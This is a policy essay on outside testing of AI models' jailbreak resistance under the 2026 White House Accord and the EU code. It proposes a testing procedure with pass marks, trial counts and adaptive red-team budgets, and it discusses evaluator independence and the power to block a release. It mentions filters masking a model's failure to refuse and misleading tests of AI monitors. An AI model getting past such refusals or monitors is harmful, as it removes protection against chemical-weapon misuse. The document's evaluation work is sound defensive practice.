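In the United States, outside testing depends on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for risks such as help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

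The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have not signed it.

The original text had no deadlines. The White House announced some in early December after meeting the companies, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the statement. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board review by the same date.

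The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As reported, the terms set no pass mark, minimum access or duty to publish the results, and they don't clearly require a jailbreak test. The December statement emphasises models that access computer systems unexpectedly, which can happen without a jailbreak, so an auditor could spend months on that problem and never try to get past a refusal.

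### A procedure for testing a release

One test can combine the best parts of these rules. Suppose a company plans to release a reasoning model in March and wants to advertise the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

Independent testing should begin with a claim that could be proved wrong, such as "A novice with an ordinary account and a month to try can't get reliable help making a chemical weapon." This claim specifies the attacker, the access, the time and the harm, while "Our model is safe" is too vague to test. A company worried about professional hackers would need a different claim and a different test, because one good answer might be enough for a professional.

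The company and the evaluator should agree on a pass mark before either sees any results. If they want 95% confidence that no more than 1% of a defined set of attacks succeed, the number of trials they need depends on how many successful attacks they will allow.

| Failures allowed | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A company that hadn't fixed these numbers could run 299 trials, see one failure, and keep adding trials until the result looked good enough. It could also decide afterwards that the failure was too minor to count. Agreeing on the grading rules in advance prevents this, particularly if independent chemists judge the doubtful answers.

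The test should cover the version that customers will get. The evaluator should record identifiers for the weights, filters and settings so it can later check whether the company released the same system. If the final version isn't ready until the last week, the evaluator can do most of the testing on an earlier version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Testing the complete product estimates what an attacker would face, but it can hide the failure of one safeguard. SecureBio found this with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose filters hid the model's failure to refuse. The evaluator should therefore also test the model with its filters off, and test the filters on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For an open-weight model, the result without filters matters most, and the evaluator should also try retraining the weights.

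Fixed prompts are enough for the trials in the table, but the evaluator also needs attackers who adapt. Their budget should include the number of people, their skills, their hours, their computing power and what the company told them. Suppose that ten experts spend 40 hours each and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries happen at random at a constant average rate *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

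*λ* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

With *T* = 400 hours, the average time to find a jailbreak is probably at least 400/3, or about 133 hours. The assumption is crude, because experts learn as they work and may all miss the same idea. But the calculation shows why 400 hours of testing without a jailbreak doesn't mean that one takes 400 hours to find.

The choice of attacks also affects a test's results. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute published a case study on how this choice can make tests of AI monitors misleading. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having two teams plan their attacks separately before they share ideas.

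The company should measure over-refusal on the same system, and with the same settings, as in the jailbreak test. Otherwise it could tighten a filter for that test and loosen it for the harmless questions. For a claim about chemical weapons, the harmless questions should come from people such as chemistry teachers, toxicologists and factory safety officers, because general chat contains too few questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful. The company and the evaluator should agree in advance on how many refusals of harmless questions are too many.

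If the model fails, the company repairs it and the evaluator tests it again with new prompts. Reusing the old prompts would mostly test whether the company had fixed those examples. The evaluator should report every round, because repeated testing gives a weak model more chances to pass by luck. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests if it doesn't improve.

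The evaluator should publish its methods, the versions it tested, the attack budget, the failures and anything it couldn't test. It should also disclose who paid, who chose the evaluator and whether the company could change the report. Dangerous details can go into a private annex for the company and, where the risk is serious enough, the government.

### "Resists 99% of jailbreaks"

If the company skips all this and announces that its model "resists 99% of jailbreaks", the claim could be true of an excellent system or a poor one.

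| Missing fact | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| What the 99% counts | Harmful requests, after many attempts on each | Single attempts |
| Subject | Chemical weapons alone | An average that includes insults and song lyrics |
| Attacks | New ones adapted to this model | Old ones from public lists |
| System | The version on sale | An earlier version with stricter filters |
| Success | Experts found no useful help | The answer contained a refusal phrase |
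| Harmless requests | Few refused, with the rate published | Unknown |
| Tester | An outside group free to publish | The company's own staff |

Suppose the company adds that the model resisted 990 of 1,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.7%, so the test supports a claim of at least 98.3% resistance to attacks of that kind. But if the prompts came from 50 harmful requests with 20 attacks on each, the ten failures might involve ten different requests. An attacker who tried all 20 attacks on each request would then get help with 10 of the 50 requests, or 20%.

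Good evidence would support a narrower claim. After following the procedure, for example, the company might be able to say:

> In February, an outside evaluator attacked the release version of the model with its filters on. The model gave useful help with chemical weapons in 1 of 473 trials. Ten experts found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours. The model refused 12 of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions.

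This is too long for an advertising slogan, but a buyer could compare it with a rival's results and an expert could dispute it. It doesn't cover hacking or biology, which would need separate tests.

### Short deadlines, secrets and paid evaluators

A practical objection is that evaluators rarely get enough time. SecureBio had under three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report, and some other outside testers have had only days with a model. To support a claim that a jailbreak takes experts at least 500 hours on average, the formula above requires about 1,500 hours without a success, which would take ten full-time experts almost four weeks.

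Developers could give evaluators earlier access, hire more of them or delay the release. If they won't do any of these, they should claim less about the model's safety. A short test can still find serious problems, and one jailbreak found on the first day disproves a claim that there are none. Short tests provide much weaker support for the reassuring claims that companies most want to make.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, and governments worry that a detailed report would teach people how to attack the model. Both concerns are legitimate. Under the UK principles, a company need not share every detail of its safeguards with everyone involved. Under the EU code, the AI Office normally gets the full report while the public gets a summary. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says full publication with only dangerous information removed would have been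 ideal, but calls the summaries a significant improvement on current practice.

Publishing the number of attempts, the testers' hours, the versions tested and the over-refusal rate would rarely help an attacker. A company that keeps even these secret is probably protecting its reputation. If some details would be dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could check the private annex and state publicly whether it agrees with the conclusion.

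Payment is a harder problem because an evaluator that depends on developers for money or access may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. The White House Accord leaves this incentive in place, since each company hires its own auditor. Contracts can help by fixing the fee in advance and giving the developer no veto, as Concordia's did when DeepSeek paid it to test V4 Pro, but DeepSeek can still choose another evaluator next time.

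Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then depend less on payment from the company whose model they test. However, the forum represents the developers, so a fund it controlled could still favour evaluators the industry likes. It would be better for a government body or an independent board to assign an evaluator to each model. A think tank called interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would also help exclude incompetent or captured ones.

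Evaluators can lack independence even if the developer doesn't pay them. They may need the developer's goodwill to get early access, and a charity or government that funds them has its own interests. If these relationships are published, readers know where to look for bias, although disclosure doesn't remove it.

### Small companies and changes after launch

If experts charge $250 an hour, 400 hours of red teaming costs $100,000. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford this, but a ten-person start-up may not be able to. Requiring the full test for every model would help the largest companies by driving out smaller competitors.

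The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. The exemption for comparably safe models should also save money if the comparison is sound. A start-up that makes a small change to another company's model shouldn't have to repeat every test, but it should check whether its own training has weakened the model's refusals. The amount of testing should depend mainly on what the model can do, because small companies can also release dangerous models. For those models, public funding for the test would be better than an exemption.

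Even a thorough test goes out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. The developer may have changed the model or its filters, or someone may have found a new attack. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute gave new ways around safeguards as an example of an outside development that affects what a model can do.

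Under the EU code, a company must finish a new assessment before it releases any planned change that materially undermines its reasons for calling a model acceptable. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But developers may adjust filters every few days, and a four-week test for each adjustment would delay urgent repairs. They could run a quick set of fixed tests after every change and bring back the outside evaluator when the results drop, they replace an important safeguard, or someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Between outside evaluations, any advertised result should include the date and version of the test.

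### Advice, audits and the power to stop a release

The consequences of outside testing depend on the tester's role. An evaluator may only give advice, which the developer can ignore. An auditor checks the developer's claims or practices against a standard and reports whether they meet it. A regulator may have the power to block a release until the model passes.

The UK AI Security Institute's role is mostly advisory. techUK (2024), a British industry group, explained that the institute did not intend its early tests to certify products as "safe" or "unsafe". The institute can therefore experiment with new methods without approving every product, and companies may be more willing to show it their weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is also cautious. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's findings, make the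 methods more robust or add missing expertise. This leaves developers to decide when it is appropriate.

At the Accord's launch, Vice President JD Vance emphasised that the Trump administration prefers cooperation to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed the Accord, but called it only "a start".

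Supporters of audits think voluntary advice leaves too much to the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced a non-profit that wants outside audits of all frontier AI. He defines an audit as checking a developer's safety and security claims and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with many co-authors, argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In Europe, interface would make assessment the default and exempt a company only if it can't find a qualified assessor in four weeks. This rule would be much easier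 to enforce than one that requires "reasonable efforts".

A company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report and still launch the next day. Under the Accord, the board committee should make sure the company fixes the problems, but the board also answers to shareholders who may want the launch to go ahead.

The EU has come closest to having the power to stop a release. The code's signatories promise to withhold models with unacceptable risks, and the Commission can order a recall if they break the rules. In the US, the Tech Policy Press writer who wanted reviews of open-weight models also supported banning models that fail them. The case for this power is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

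The main arguments against letting officials block a release are that they may lack the expertise to judge a model, block useful products out of caution or use the power for political reasons. A published pass mark would limit all three problems but not eliminate them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, the company replied that the jailbreak behind the order was minor. Neither side could point to an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model came off the market.
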